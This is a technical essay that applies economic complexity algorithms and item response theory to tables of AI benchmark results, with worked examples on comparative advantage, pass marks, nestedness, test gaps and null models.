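If the random numbers are independent, a structured share of α corresponds to a correlation of α² / (α² + (1 − α)²) between any two capabilities across economies. That gives 0.90 for a structured share of 0.75, 0.31 for 0.4, and 0.22 for 0.35. The index can therefore work even when capabilities are only weakly correlated, which is encouraging for its use elsewhere. But the breaking point comes from one simulation design, and it could differ for a table with fewer rows or a different number of capabilities.

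The ten-capability average is still meaningful after the collapse, even though the index no longer tracks it. At a structured share of 0.35, an economy's general level still accounts for about three quarters of the variance in that average.

### What the index measures when capabilities are unrelated

The first invented table of AI models shows how this can happen. Model A has every capability, B lacks coding, C lacks arithmetic and D can only read, so arithmetic and coding are uncorrelated across the four models.

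For this table, two eigenvectors tie for the second-largest eigenvalue, 0.25. One has the entries 1, 1, −2 and −2 for A to D, and separates the models that can do arithmetic from those that can't. The other has the entries 1, −2, 1 and −2, and does the same for coding. Any weighted sum of the two is an equally valid second eigenvector. Their average, for example, is 1, −0.5, −0.5 and −2, which ranks the models by how many capabilities they have. The Economic Complexity Index therefore has no definite value here, and a computer would return an arbitrary mixture of the two eigenvectors.

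The tie disappears if the mix of models changes. Adding a copy of A and a copy of D raises the correlation between arithmetic and coding to 0.33. The ranking by overall ability then has an eigenvalue of 0.28, compared with 0.17 for the contrast between B and C, so the index measures overall ability. Adding a copy of B and a copy of C instead lowers the correlation to −0.33, and the contrast has the larger eigenvalue, 0.33 compared with 0.23. The index then puts B at one end, C at the other, and both A and D at 0, although A has every capability and D has only one. Fitness would still put A first and D last, because A passes every task that any other model passes, and D passes only the task that all of them pass.

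The index therefore estimates an economy's overall stock of capability, and works only if there is a dominant overall level to estimate. Even then, it doesn't show which separate capabilities the economy has.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski also constructed a case in which they say it isn't useful to call some economies more complex than others. They arranged 200 capabilities in a circle and made each of 200 economies strong in one stretch of it, with some random variation. The economies have the same average level and differ only in what they are good at.

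A network that links activities in which the same economies specialize can warn of such cases. When capabilities are correlated, demanding activities form a dense core with simpler ones around it, as products do in trade data. The circular arrangement produces a ring, like the one that real research fields form, running from medicine through biology, chemistry and physics to the social sciences and back. Capabilities in two partly overlapping groups produce two clusters joined by a bridge. Before applying the index to AI models, one could draw the same kind of network for tasks. A ring or two clusters would be a reason not to trust a single ranking.

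Other simulations varied the data given to the algorithm. When all economies and activities were the same size and the data contained no noise, an eigenvector calculated from raw output recovered capabilities as well as the index did. It failed once sizes could differ by a factor of up to about 22,000. Revealed comparative advantage corrected for size, but an eigenvector calculated from its values failed when 30% of output was noise. The index still worked because it reduces those values to ones and zeros. An eigenvector calculated from their logarithms also worked. AI models have nothing equivalent to the size of a country's economy, so size is not a reason to process their test results this way, but noise is still a problem on tests where models can guess.

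### When the index is only a count

Hidalgo and Stojkoski also consider a model with thresholds. Each economy has a capability level K(c), each activity requires a level K(p), and output is proportional to K(c)/K(p), up to a maximum of 1. An economy that meets the requirement produces the full amount, and additional capability does not increase its output.

If a 1 means that an economy meets the requirement, the table is perfectly nested, like a staircase. The index then ranks economies in the same order as a count of their successes. For example, if three AI models pass three, two and one of three nested tasks, their index values before standardization are 1, −0.5 and −2. These values are spaced differently from the counts but give the same order, so the algorithm adds nothing to the ranking.

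In a small example, applying revealed comparative advantage to this kind of output produces two blocks, as in the one-capability model, and not the staircase that Hidalgo and Stojkoski describe. Suppose two economies have levels 1 and 2, and two activities have requirements 1 and 2. The weaker economy produces 1 unit of the easy activity and 0.5 of the hard one, and the stronger economy produces 1 of each. The easy activity makes up 50% of the stronger economy's output but 57% of the world's, so the stronger economy gets a 0 for it, where a staircase would have a 1.

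The difference matters for AI models because a pass/fail table directly records whether a model has cleared a threshold, so a single ability would produce a staircase pattern in which each model passes every test that weaker models pass. Hidalgo and Stojkoski argue that real economies don't follow this pattern, because the economic complexity index predicts growth better than diversification does.

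None of these results covers the fitness-complexity algorithm. Hidalgo and Stojkoski name it among the alternatives that researchers could test in the same way, but they didn't test it.

### Models that separate the capabilities

A method has to estimate more than one number per row to list separate capabilities. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (Utkovski, Pradier and colleagues, 2017) does this by splitting the export table into two smaller ones. The first uses ones and zeros to show which capabilities each country has. The second gives each capability a weight for each product. A country is likely to export a product if its capabilities' weights for that product add up to a high number.

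The method infers the number of capabilities from the data. It starts from an assumption called the Indian buffet process, in which customers at a restaurant choose from an endless row of dishes. Each customer picks dishes that earlier customers chose, with a probability that depends on each dish's popularity, then tries a few new ones. Here, the customers are countries and the dishes are capabilities. Utkovski and colleagues changed the standard version so that some countries can have many more capabilities than others. They also added one capability that every country has, and favored solutions in which each other capability matters for only a few products.

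For 126 countries and 744 products in 2010, the method found 15 capabilities besides the shared one. These are four of them:

| Products with the highest weights | Average number of countries with the capability | A country with few other capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knitted undergarments, women's outerwear, men's shirts | 46 | Sri Lanka |
| Electrical machinery, car stereos, data-processing equipment | 17 | Malaysia |
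| Organic chemicals, vaccines, medicines | 19 | Ireland |
| Pumps, ash and residues, wood pulp, paper, worked nickel | 23 | Russia |

A reader could label the first three as clothing, electronics and pharmaceuticals. The fourth has no obvious name, and the output doesn't show whether it is a real capability or a by-product of the method.

Utkovski and colleagues applied the same method again to the table of countries and capabilities, and found one higher-level feature that separates diversified countries from the rest. Machinery, vehicles and pharmaceuticals had a lot of weight in it, while clothing, farming and consumer electronics had little or none. This suggests that the same data can contain both an overall level and separate capabilities, and that a single index captures only the overall level.

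Utkovski and colleagues hid 10% of the table's cells and predicted them. Their method was about as accurate as two common ways of splitting a table, with an error score of 1.62 compared with 1.61 and 1.68. On a more detailed list of 4,890 products, it was somewhat less accurate than either. It did better on coherence, which measures how often the same countries export the leading products of a capability. It scored −141, compared with about −264 for the alternatives, and values closer to zero are better. However, coherence is calculated from the same exports as the capabilities themselves, so a good score only shows that the products grouped together tend to be exported by the same countries, which doesn't establish that the capabilities are real.

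The forecasts are stronger evidence. Utkovski and colleagues identified products that a country did not export competitively in 2010 but that its inferred capabilities made likely. Within four years, 32% to 44% of these became competitive exports, depending on the cutoff for a positive prediction, compared with 7% of products picked at random. But random selection is a weak baseline, and a simpler method based on products that countries often export together might also have beaten it.

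The additive weights conflict with the Lego analogy because they let one capability make up for the lack of another. The method's "capabilities" are therefore closer to families of products than to ingredients such as reliable property rights. Applied to AI models, the method could predict some success on a task that needs both arithmetic and coding, even for a model that can do only one of them.

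*Across Time and (Product) Space* (Huang and Chen, 2025) makes different assumptions. It groups capabilities into blocks, and capabilities in the same block, as looms and dyes might be, are more likely to be needed for the same product. Each simulated product starts by requiring one capability and then adds others, with related ones more likely to be added. Each country has a set of capabilities, and the method estimates how well a country can replace a missing capability with related ones. The strict Lego rule is the extreme case in which it can't replace them at all.

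Huang and Chen infer a country's capabilities by searching for the set that best reproduces how its exports are spread between simple and complex products. They use simulated annealing, which tries many random changes and gradually becomes less likely to accept those that make the fit worse. For 222 countries in 2005, the fitted sets removed on average 17% of the uncertainty about this spread, compared with assuming a uniform spread.

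The number of capabilities that Huang and Chen inferred for each country, and the average complexity of those capabilities, each had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the Economic Complexity Index. This supports the index less strongly than it appears to, because some agreement was likely from the start. The product side of the index is a complexity ranking of real products, and Huang and Chen used that ranking both to set the size of the simulated products and to describe each country's exports in the search.

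They also report that average capability complexity, together with some standard economic variables, explained 15% of the variation in countries' later growth, compared with 11% for the index. But only the first calculation included population, which may account for part of the gain.

A more basic limitation is that the inferred capabilities are not meant to match particular capabilities in the real world, as Huang and Chen say themselves. They add that the search may not have found the best solution or the only one, so two quite different sets of capabilities might fit a country's exports equally well. The method is therefore better suited to studying why complexity scores behave as they do than to finding out what a particular country or AI model can do.

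### A test on chess players

Chess, unlike trade, has an independent measure of skill for every row of the table. *Quantifying the complexity and similarity of chess openings* (De Marzo and Servedio, 2023) uses games from the website Lichess, which rates players by their results. The rows are players and the columns are openings, the established sequences of first moves. A standard encyclopedia sorts openings into 500 types, and De Marzo and Servedio counted each type separately for White and Black.

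They ran a stabilized version of the fitness-complexity algorithm, which Servedio had helped develop, on 18,253 players and 988 openings. The data came from about 3.7 million blitz games, which last a few minutes per player. Each cell held the share of a player's games that began with that opening, rather than a one or a zero. The shares add up to 1, so a player's fitness becomes the average complexity of the openings played, and playing more openings no longer raises it automatically.

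The algorithm did not use the ratings, yet the rank correlation between fitness and rating was 0.64. It was 0.55 for slower games and 0.30 for bullet chess, the fastest kind. De Marzo and Servedio think that speed matters more than knowledge of openings in bullet chess, while players with more time can work out good moves in an unfamiliar opening. Among both the weakest and the strongest players, higher fitness did not go with a higher rating. De Marzo and Servedio suggest that beginners have more basic things to learn, and that strong players also need skills such as handling endgames and managing their time.

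The complexity scores also made sense. Players rated between 1500 and 1600 relied mainly on low-complexity openings, while players rated between 2300 and 2400 used simple openings less and complex openings more. Some of the simplest openings never appeared in 138 games played by Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time.

The result depended heavily on how the columns were defined. When De Marzo and Servedio replaced the encyclopedia's types with the exact first six moves, counting each player's moves separately, the correlation between fitness and rating disappeared. They also found no correlation with other lengths of up to eight moves, or when they kept only the most common sequences. The games and the algorithm had not changed, so the useful information came partly from the experts who grouped the openings. A table of AI test results could have the same problem, because someone has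 to decide whether each column is a question, a topic or a whole benchmark.

The table also differs from AI test results because it records which openings people chose, not whether they played them well, whereas a passing score on an AI test records success. De Marzo and Servedio did not compare fitness with the Economic Complexity Index or with simpler measures, such as the number of openings a player uses. Their study therefore shows that fitness can track a real skill, but not that the algorithm is needed to measure it.

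To look for separate kinds of knowledge, De Marzo and Servedio used a different method, based on relatedness. They took 2,513 players rated above 2000 and linked two openings if more players used both than expected by chance, given how popular each opening was and how many openings each player used. The network split into ten clusters. Three matched White's main first moves, and seven matched Black's main replies. These families are well known to chess experts but don't follow directly from the encyclopedia's categories. When they repeated the clustering, they got two arrangements about equally often, which differed in where the French Defence and some related openings belonged.

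De Marzo and Servedio also used the same network to predict which new openings players would take up. They relied on the idea that people take up activities close to those they already know, which is similar to a principle that *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) derives from a model of how economies accumulate capabilities. For each of 8,831 players, they took the openings that the player had not used between July and September 2016, and predicted that the player would take up an opening in the next three months if the player already used at least 20% of the openings linked to it. They had built the network from earlier games, so it contained no information about the months they were predicting.

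The forecast identified 47% of the openings that players went on to adopt, but only 10% of its positive predictions were correct. The F1 score, which combines these two figures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.16, compared with 0.04 for random guessing. Other time windows gave scores between 0.13 and 0.15. The score for random guessing implies that players adopted about 2% of the openings available to them, so a predicted opening was roughly five times as likely to be adopted as an average one. The forecast used only the links between openings, not fitness or complexity.

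## Do AI test results have the right shape for these algorithms?

Both algorithms work on ones and zeros, but AI test results are usually percentages. Economists convert their data to ones and zeros using revealed comparative advantage. Doing this with AI scores removes the difference between strong and weak models, which most people would want to know first. A fixed pass mark keeps that difference, but someone has to choose the mark, and guessing and saturated tests distort the resulting table of ones and zeros.

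### Comparative advantage removes overall ability

The revealed comparative advantage of model i in task t is:

R(i, t) = (i's score on t × sum of all scores) / (sum of i's scores × sum of all scores on t)

The cell becomes a 1 if R is at least 1, and a 0 otherwise. Suppose two models take two tests:

| | Easy test | Hard test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Model B | 45 | 30 | 75 |
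| Total | 135 | 90 | 225 |

For A on the easy test, R = (90 × 225) / (150 × 135) = 1. The other three cells also equal 1, so the converted table doesn't show that A scored twice as high as B.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski prove that this happens whenever the data are multiplicatively separable, meaning that each cell is a number for its row times a number for its column. Here the row numbers are 2 and 1, and the column numbers are 45 and 30. In general, let each score be f(i) × g(t), and let F and G be the sums of all the f and g values. Model i's total is then f(i) × G, task t's total is F × g(t), and the sum of all scores is F × G. Therefore:

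R(i, t) = (f(i) × g(t) × F × G) / (f(i) × G × F × g(t)) = 1

Every model looks equally specialized in every task, so the Economic Complexity Index has no information to rank them with. The index produces meaningful rankings of real economies, so Hidalgo and Stojkoski conclude that real production can't be separable.

Test scores usually aren't separable either, if only because they can't exceed 100. If B scores 60 on the easy test, A can't score twice as much. Suppose B scores 60 and 20:

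| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 (R = 0.92, becomes 0) | 60 (R = 1.15, becomes 1) |
| Model B | 60 (R = 1.15, becomes 1) | 20 (R = 0.72, becomes 0) |

A now gets a 0 for the easy test, on which it scored 90, because that test provides 60% of A's points but 65% of all points. B gets a 1 for the same test with a score of 60. The fitness-complexity algorithm would give the two models the same score. The Economic Complexity Index would put them at opposite ends of its scale, but we couldn't tell which end is better, because the index's sign is arbitrary and both models have a diversification of 1.

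A guessing floor has the opposite effect. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives a score of about 25. If A scores 90 on the easy test and 30 on the hard one, and B scores 45 and 25, A's proportional lead is smaller on the hard test, so the ones and zeros swap places. B then gets a 1 for the hard test, although its score is no better than chance. Hidalgo and Stojkoski find a similar reversal in a model where every economy has some baseline output, which makes strong economies appear to specialize in less demanding activities.

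Trade data need this correction because countries and markets differ enormously in size. Hidalgo and Stojkoski note that the US economy is more than 1,000 times the size of Mozambique's, and that crude oil exports are about 20,000 times those of wool hair waste. India exports more pharmaceuticals than Denmark, but it is also a far larger country. A model's total score, by contrast, reflects the ability researchers are trying to measure, so dividing by it discards much of that information.

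Converting scores to passes and failures first doesn't help if the correction is applied afterwards. The earlier table of four models and five tasks has 11 passes, so R for each pass is 11 divided by the product of the model's diversification and the task's ubiquity. A's pass on t1, the easiest task, has an R of 11/16 and becomes a 0. B's and C's passes on t1 also become 0s, so D, the weakest model, is the only one with a 1 on that task.

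Comparative advantage can still help someone divide work between two models, because it shows what each does relatively well. But it is the wrong first step for finding out which model is more capable.

### Choosing a pass mark

The alternative is to give a 1 to every score at or above a fixed mark, but the result depends on the mark, and nothing in the scores shows which mark to use. With a mark of 50, the second table becomes nested, because A passes both tests and B passes only the easy one. With a mark of 70, A passes only the easy test and B passes nothing, so the method of reflections can't score B without dividing by zero. With a mark of 20, both models pass both tests and tie.

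*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested whether four AI models were more often right when they behaved consistently across repeated runs, and the result depended on the scoring rule. On the 36 hardest questions, consistency went with lower accuracy for three of the four models. Under a looser rule, which accepted answers that shared enough words with the correct one, it went with higher accuracy for all four, by 9 to 16 percentage points.

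A relative pass mark, such as the median score, would avoid the need to choose a fixed number. But about half the models would then pass each test, so ubiquity would no longer show that some tests are harder than others. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, go further by turning all results into rankings of the models on each question. They accept that this loses information, but argue that rankings hold up better than accuracy when the test set changes.

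Guessing is a more serious problem when each column is a single question. Suppose ten weak models know nothing about a hard question with four options and guess independently. The chance that at least one of them gets it right is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. The fitness-complexity algorithm would then give nearly every hard question a low complexity. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test that includes grammar questions with two possible answers, each question got a correct answer from at least one model in at least one run. The algorithm is much safer to use on questions that require a written answer than on multiple-choice questions.

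Old tests create the opposite problem, because columns fill up as models improve. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) placed 12 models and 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty. The hardest questions rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models were well above 3.0. Those models are now old, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is clearly saturated, as are many other classic tests of science, mathematics and coding.

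A full column contains no information about which model is stronger, but it can still change the scores. In the earlier example with ten strong and ten weak models, the weak models' fitness fell to zero when there were 30 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Adding another 20 tasks that every model passes would raise their fitness to 0.2, compared with 1.8 for the strong models. Anyone running the fitness-complexity algorithm should therefore remove saturated tasks, or at least check how much they affect the result.

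Empty columns, for questions that no model answered correctly, must also be removed because both algorithms would otherwise divide by zero. This can remove much of a new benchmark. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of finding information on the web, 244 of the 423 questions had no correct answer from any of the five models. Of the remaining 179, 49 were each solved by only one model. Those 49 successes are valuable because they may indicate a distinct ability, but each could also be luck.

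### Do stronger models pass everything that weaker models pass?

Researchers who estimate the difficulty of test questions often assume a nested pattern. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), for example, starts from the idea that only sufficiently capable test-takers can solve hard problems, while a broader range can solve easy ones. Recent AI models follow this pattern on average, with exceptions.

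OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna solved 96.0% of the easy problems and 69.0% of the hard ones in *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning in Bangla. If we draw one easy and one hard problem at random, the chance that it solves only the easy one is 0.96 × 0.31, or about 30%, and the chance that it solves only the hard one is 0.04 × 0.69, or about 3%. For the weaker Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 91.6% and 59.6%, these chances are about 37% and 5%. A model that solves only the hard problem breaks the nested pattern if another model solves only the easy one.

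Some reversals are much larger. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, did better on harder problems in some languages. Its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% in Swahili and from 22.9% to 41.9% in Telugu as the problems got harder. On the harder problems, the model mostly stopped reasoning in the language of the question, and the paper suggests that switching to a language it knew better may have helped. At the other end of the range, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails one question from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Humans get that question wrong too, and such cases seem to be getting harder to find.

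The most detailed evidence comes from older open models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a complete table of 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Phi-3-mini and a DeepSeek model answered 3,253 and 3,239 questions correctly. In a perfectly nested table, they would disagree on just 14 questions. They disagreed on 2,158, and the model with the lower total solved 1,072 questions that the other missed. Two models with the same totals but unrelated successes would disagree on about 2,830, so this pair is much closer to unrelated than to nested. But Luo and colleagues chose the pair to illustrate a contrast, and most pairs may disagree less.

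*ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more orderly pattern. On four benchmarks with 20 models each, the stronger models solved what the weaker ones solved and more, apart from noise. Both findings may be right, because nesting is easier when models differ widely in ability than when their totals are nearly equal. Huang and colleagues also cut a general knowledge benchmark from 14,042 questions to 446, and the shorter version ranked 20 other models almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). This is evidence for a stable overall ranking but not for nestedness, because two models could pass entirely different questions and still score equally on any balanced sample.

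Departures from nestedness can indicate separate capabilities, but many have less interesting causes. On a logic task with yes-or-no questions, one of the models that Luo and colleagues studied got all 122 questions right where the answer was "yes" and all 128 wrong where it was "no". Another did the reverse. We would expect these results if the first model always answered "yes" and the second always answered "no". An algorithm that groups questions by which models pass them could easily count these two habits as two abilities.

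Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's score. Excluding that contribution moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th, while half of all models moved by 61 places or fewer. But the adjustment didn't clearly improve the ranking. In a separate experiment, the ranking's correlation with one obtained by scoring the text of the answers fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after a similar adjustment.

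Some of the remaining pattern is systematic, so the table reflects more than a single level of ability. Luo and colleagues hid some results for 100 models and predicted them from each model's overall performance, the task and the correct answer. The predictions improved in all ten trials when they added information about which models tended to do well on the same questions. This improvement doesn't establish that the additional factor is a capability.

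Faulty questions also break the pattern. If the answer key is wrong, the strongest models may fail a question that weaker ones pass. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) looks for such questions by measuring how well success on one question predicts success on each of the others, assuming that the relationship never slopes downward. A human then reviews the questions with weak or negative relationships. On three AI benchmarks with known faults, this method was consistently among the best at ranking the faulty questions first.

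However, using such a filter before an economic complexity algorithm could hide the capabilities the algorithm is meant to find. In the first invented table, solving a word problem and fixing a bug are uncorrelated because they require different capabilities. The filter would count this against both tasks, and removing either would make the table more nested and hide one of the capabilities. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a question may correlate poorly with the total score because the test measures several things, and that the cut-off for a related measure is arbitrary. It is safer to remove a question only after a person has found something wrong with it.

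### How models and tests get into the table

A trade table lists most of the world's countries once each, while a table of AI models contains whichever models someone decided to test, many of which may be near-copies. Luo and colleagues took their models from a public leaderboard that includes many modified versions of the same originals. Two versions of Mistral 7B, trained with slightly different methods, differed by only 17 correct answers out of 5,761.

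Copies matter because both algorithms use how few models pass a test to compute their scores. In the earlier four-model table, C ranks second by fitness because it alone passes t5. Adding an exact copy of C means two models pass t5, so t5's complexity falls and B overtakes C, although neither model has changed. Keeping only one model from each family would reduce the problem. Huang and colleagues also recommend including models across a wide range of accuracy, because models of similar strength give nearly identical results on many questions.

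The choice of columns resembles trade data even less. Trade statisticians decide how finely to divide products into categories, but they don't add a category because a particular country can't make the product. Some benchmark designers do look for tasks that current models fail. *M-GATE* uses grammar questions chosen because they had tricked a fixed panel of models. Those models, and others with similar judgments, then scored below chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 0.36, and Qwen 3-235B the lowest, −0.34. A low score on such a test partly reflects how much a model resembles the panel. The resulting table would make the panel's weaknesses look more important than those of other models.

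Benchmark tables also have many gaps, because laboratories and testers choose which tests to run. The public table in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of its cells contain a score, compared with 6% in the table mentioned earlier.

The gaps follow the release dates of models and benchmarks, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), so they aren't random. If new models took only new tests and old models took only old ones, counting empty cells as failures would split the table into two blocks with no columns in common. The Economic Complexity Index would separate old models from new ones, and fitness couldn't compare the two groups directly.

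A ranking can stay nearly the same despite many gaps if the method ignores empty cells. Ghosh and colleagues compare models only on questions that both have answered, then estimate one score per model from all the comparisons. Their rankings stayed close to those from the full data even with 95% of the results missing. But a chain of comparisons has to connect all the models, and their guarantee that few comparisons are enough assumes that the models to compare are chosen at random. The method also produces only a ranking, so it can't show separate capabilities. A complete table from one benchmark, like the one Luo and colleagues used, is a better starting point for finding those than a large table with many gaps.

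Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Zhou and colleagues concluded that it affected many questions in the 11 benchmarks they studied. A remembered answer distorts the scores just as a lucky guess does. The closest equivalent in trade is re-export, where a country exports goods that another country made.

AI results also depend on how the test is run. When Luo and colleagues changed the labels on multiple-choice options, such as A and B, without changing the options' wording or order, 18 open models switched to a different option in 43% of cases. Results can change even when the same test is repeated. In *M-GATE*, a model's best and worst accuracy across three runs in one language typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice what chance would produce with 100 questions.

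Trade data also contain errors and temporary shocks, but a country's exports don't change with the wording of a question, as an AI model's test results can. Tools can also affect the results. All five models in *HyperBrowseComp* had built-in internet search, so its results describe each model together with its search tool. Each row of a model-by-task matrix therefore needs to specify the model, prompt, tools and number of attempts, because the same model could have quite different ones and zeros under other conditions.

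## How do these algorithms relate to item response theory?

Item response theory is the standard method for scoring large educational tests, including the SAT and the GRE, as Chen, Mitra and colleagues note in *HITSNDIFFS* (2024). Like the economists' algorithms, it starts from a table of passes and failures. But it treats each result as partly chance and estimates the probability of a pass, so one surprising result doesn't have to change the scores much.

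Economic complexity algorithms and item response theory developed separately, but some of their equations are identical. The simplest item response model is also the model trade researchers use to generate random tables when they test whether a pattern in exports could be due to chance. The method of reflections has also reappeared as a way to rank people who answer multiple-choice questions.

### From ability to the chance of a pass

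The Rasch model gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. Only the difference between them matters:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. If its ability is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three points lower, the chance is 5%.

The Rasch model assumes that the chance of passing rises equally sharply with ability on every task. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each task a discrimination a:

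P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a test item has a discrimination of 2, an AI model whose ability is one point above the item's difficulty passes it 88% of the time, and a model one point below passes 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the rates are 62% and 38%, so a pass is much weaker evidence of ability.

The three-parameter model adds a floor c for guessing:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

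On a question with four options, the guessing parameter c might be 0.25. If the discrimination is 1, an AI model three points below the difficulty then has a 29% chance of passing, instead of 5% with c at zero. A lucky pass is therefore less surprising and is only weak evidence about the question's difficulty. The fitness-complexity algorithm has no guessing parameter, which is why lucky guesses distort its scores so much.

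### Why the Rasch model only counts passes

Let x(i) stand for e^θ for model i, and y(t) for e^(−b) for task t. In the Rasch model, the odds of a pass, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, are x(i) × y(t). The chance of a pass is therefore x(i)y(t) / (1 + x(i)y(t)), and the chance of a failure is 1 / (1 + x(i)y(t)). Multiplying these chances over all the cells gives the probability of the whole table:

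P(table) = Π x(i)^d(i) × Π y(t)^u(t) / Π (1 + x(i)y(t))

As before, d(i) is the number of tasks that model i passes and u(t) is the number of models that pass task t. In the earlier table of four models and five tasks, A passes four tasks, so x(A) appears four times in the numerator. B and C each pass three, so x(B) and x(C) appear three times each. The denominator has one factor for every cell, pass or fail. The formula does not depend on which three tasks B and C passed. *Estimating parameters of a multipartite loglinear graph model via the EM algorithm* (Bolla and Elbanna, 2014) uses this factorization to show that the row and column totals contain all the information in the table about abilities and difficulties.

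This holds only if every model takes every task. If C had never attempted t3, the denominator would have no factor for that cell. C would have passed three tasks out of four, against B's three out of five, and its estimated ability would be higher.

The best-fitting abilities and difficulties are those for which the expected number of passes equals the actual number in every row and column. Bolla and Elbanna find them by updating the two sets of values in turn:

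new x(i) = d(i) / Σ 1 / (1/y(t) + x(i)), summed over all tasks t

The update for y(t) has the same form. This alternating procedure resembles the fitness-complexity algorithm, except that it sums over every task. Fitness-complexity sums only over the tasks a model passes, so its result depends on which tasks the model passes as well as how many.

Some tables have no finite solution. All four models pass t1, so the fit keeps improving as t1's estimated difficulty falls, without limit. D passes nothing else, so its estimated ability falls without limit too, much as its fitness falls to zero. The remaining models all pass t2, which therefore can't distinguish between them. That leaves three models and three tasks, for which the Rasch model gives these chances of a pass:

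| | t3 | t4 | t5 | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86% | 57% | 57% | 2 |
| Model B | 57% | 22% | 22% | 1 |
| Model C | 57% | 22% | 22% | 1 |
| Expected passes | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

A's ability is about 1.6 points higher than that of B and C, who tie.

A perfectly nested table suits the fitness-complexity algorithm best but is the worst case for item response theory. Every estimated chance of a correct answer goes to 0% or 100%, and the abilities can be ranked but have no finite values. Analysts usually avoid this problem by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

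### The same formula as a random table

Suppose someone knows only how many tasks each model passes and how many models pass each task. De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, worked out which random table best represents this knowledge, in order to search databases for patterns that the row and column totals don't already explain.

Many probability distributions over tables have the right totals on average. De Bie chooses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(table) log P(table), which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the possible tables. Any other choice would add assumptions beyond the totals. The standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints introduces one number for each constraint, here λ(i) for each row and μ(t) for each column, and gives:

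P(table) = (1/Z) × exp[Σ λ(i)d(i) + Σ μ(t)u(t)]

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each total is a sum of cells, so every pass adds λ(i) + μ(t) to the exponent. The exponential of a sum is a product, which means that the formula splits into one factor per cell and the cells are independent of one another. De Bie stresses that this independence is a result of maximizing entropy and not an assumption. The chance of a pass in one cell is:

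P(pass) = e^(λ(i) + μ(t)) / (1 + e^(λ(i) + μ(t)))

If λ(i) is the AI model's ability and μ(t) is minus the task's difficulty, this is the Rasch formula. De Bie calls the two statistical models "formally identical", although Rasch stated the formula directly rather than deriving it from entropy.

It follows that, if the Rasch model is correct, any two tables with the same totals are equally probable. Exactly five tables have the totals of the four-model example, so all five were equally likely to occur. One is the original, and another results from swapping two passes, so that B passes t5 and C passes t3.

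Psychologists hope that the table fits this formula, because one ability per test-taker then explains the results. Trade researchers instead use the formula as a null model, a description of what to expect if only the totals matter, and look for departures from it.

De Bie looks for departures in blocks, which are groups of rows and columns where every row has a 1 in every column. The surprise of a block is the sum of −log₂ P(pass) over its cells, and De Bie divides this by the length of the block's description to favor patterns that are easy to state. In the fitted table above, C's pass on t5 has a surprise of 2.2 bits, compared with 0.8 for A's pass on t4. In a large table of AI results, a good place to look for a separate capability would be a highly surprising block, where several models all pass several tasks even though their totals make this unlikely.

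### Can the totals alone reproduce fitness?

In *Randomizing bipartite networks*, Saracco, Di Clemente and colleagues (2015) applied the same null model to exports from 1963 to 2000. The table for 2000 had 151 countries and 538 products, with ones in about 13% of its cells. They drew 5,000 random tables from the fitted model, ran the fitness-complexity algorithm on them, and compared the results with those for the actual table.

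The random tables reproduced both the relationship between fitness and diversification and the one between complexity and ubiquity. The vast majority of products and all but a few countries lay within two standard deviations of the random average, and even the countries with the lowest fitness were inside that range or just beyond it. The results were similar in other years, and the random tables also reproduced the nestedness of the actual ones. Straka and colleagues concluded in their later review that the totals are enough to account for the fitness and complexity values.

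The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Saracco and colleagues averaged by rank rather than by country. They compared the highest fitness in the actual table with the highest fitness in each random table, whichever country had it, and did the same for the second highest and so on. They note that different countries can hold the same rank in different random tables.

The five tables that have the same totals as the four-model example show why this matters. In four of them, the fitness values from highest to lowest are 2.42, 0.97, 0.61 and 0. In the fifth, A alone passes both t4 and t5, and every other model's fitness falls to zero. C is second in two of the first four tables and B is second in the other two, so the totals don't indicate which should be higher. A comparison by rank would still find that the totals reproduce fitness very well.

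C's lead over B in the original table is therefore pure chance if the Rasch model is correct, but it might reflect a real difference if the Rasch model is wrong. To test this on AI data, one could fit the Rasch model, simulate several thousand tables from it, and record the range of fitness values for each AI model. If nearly every AI model's actual fitness fell inside its range, fitness would add little to a Rasch fit, which on a complete table ranks AI models by the number of tasks they pass. If many fell outside, the tasks responsible would be worth examining.

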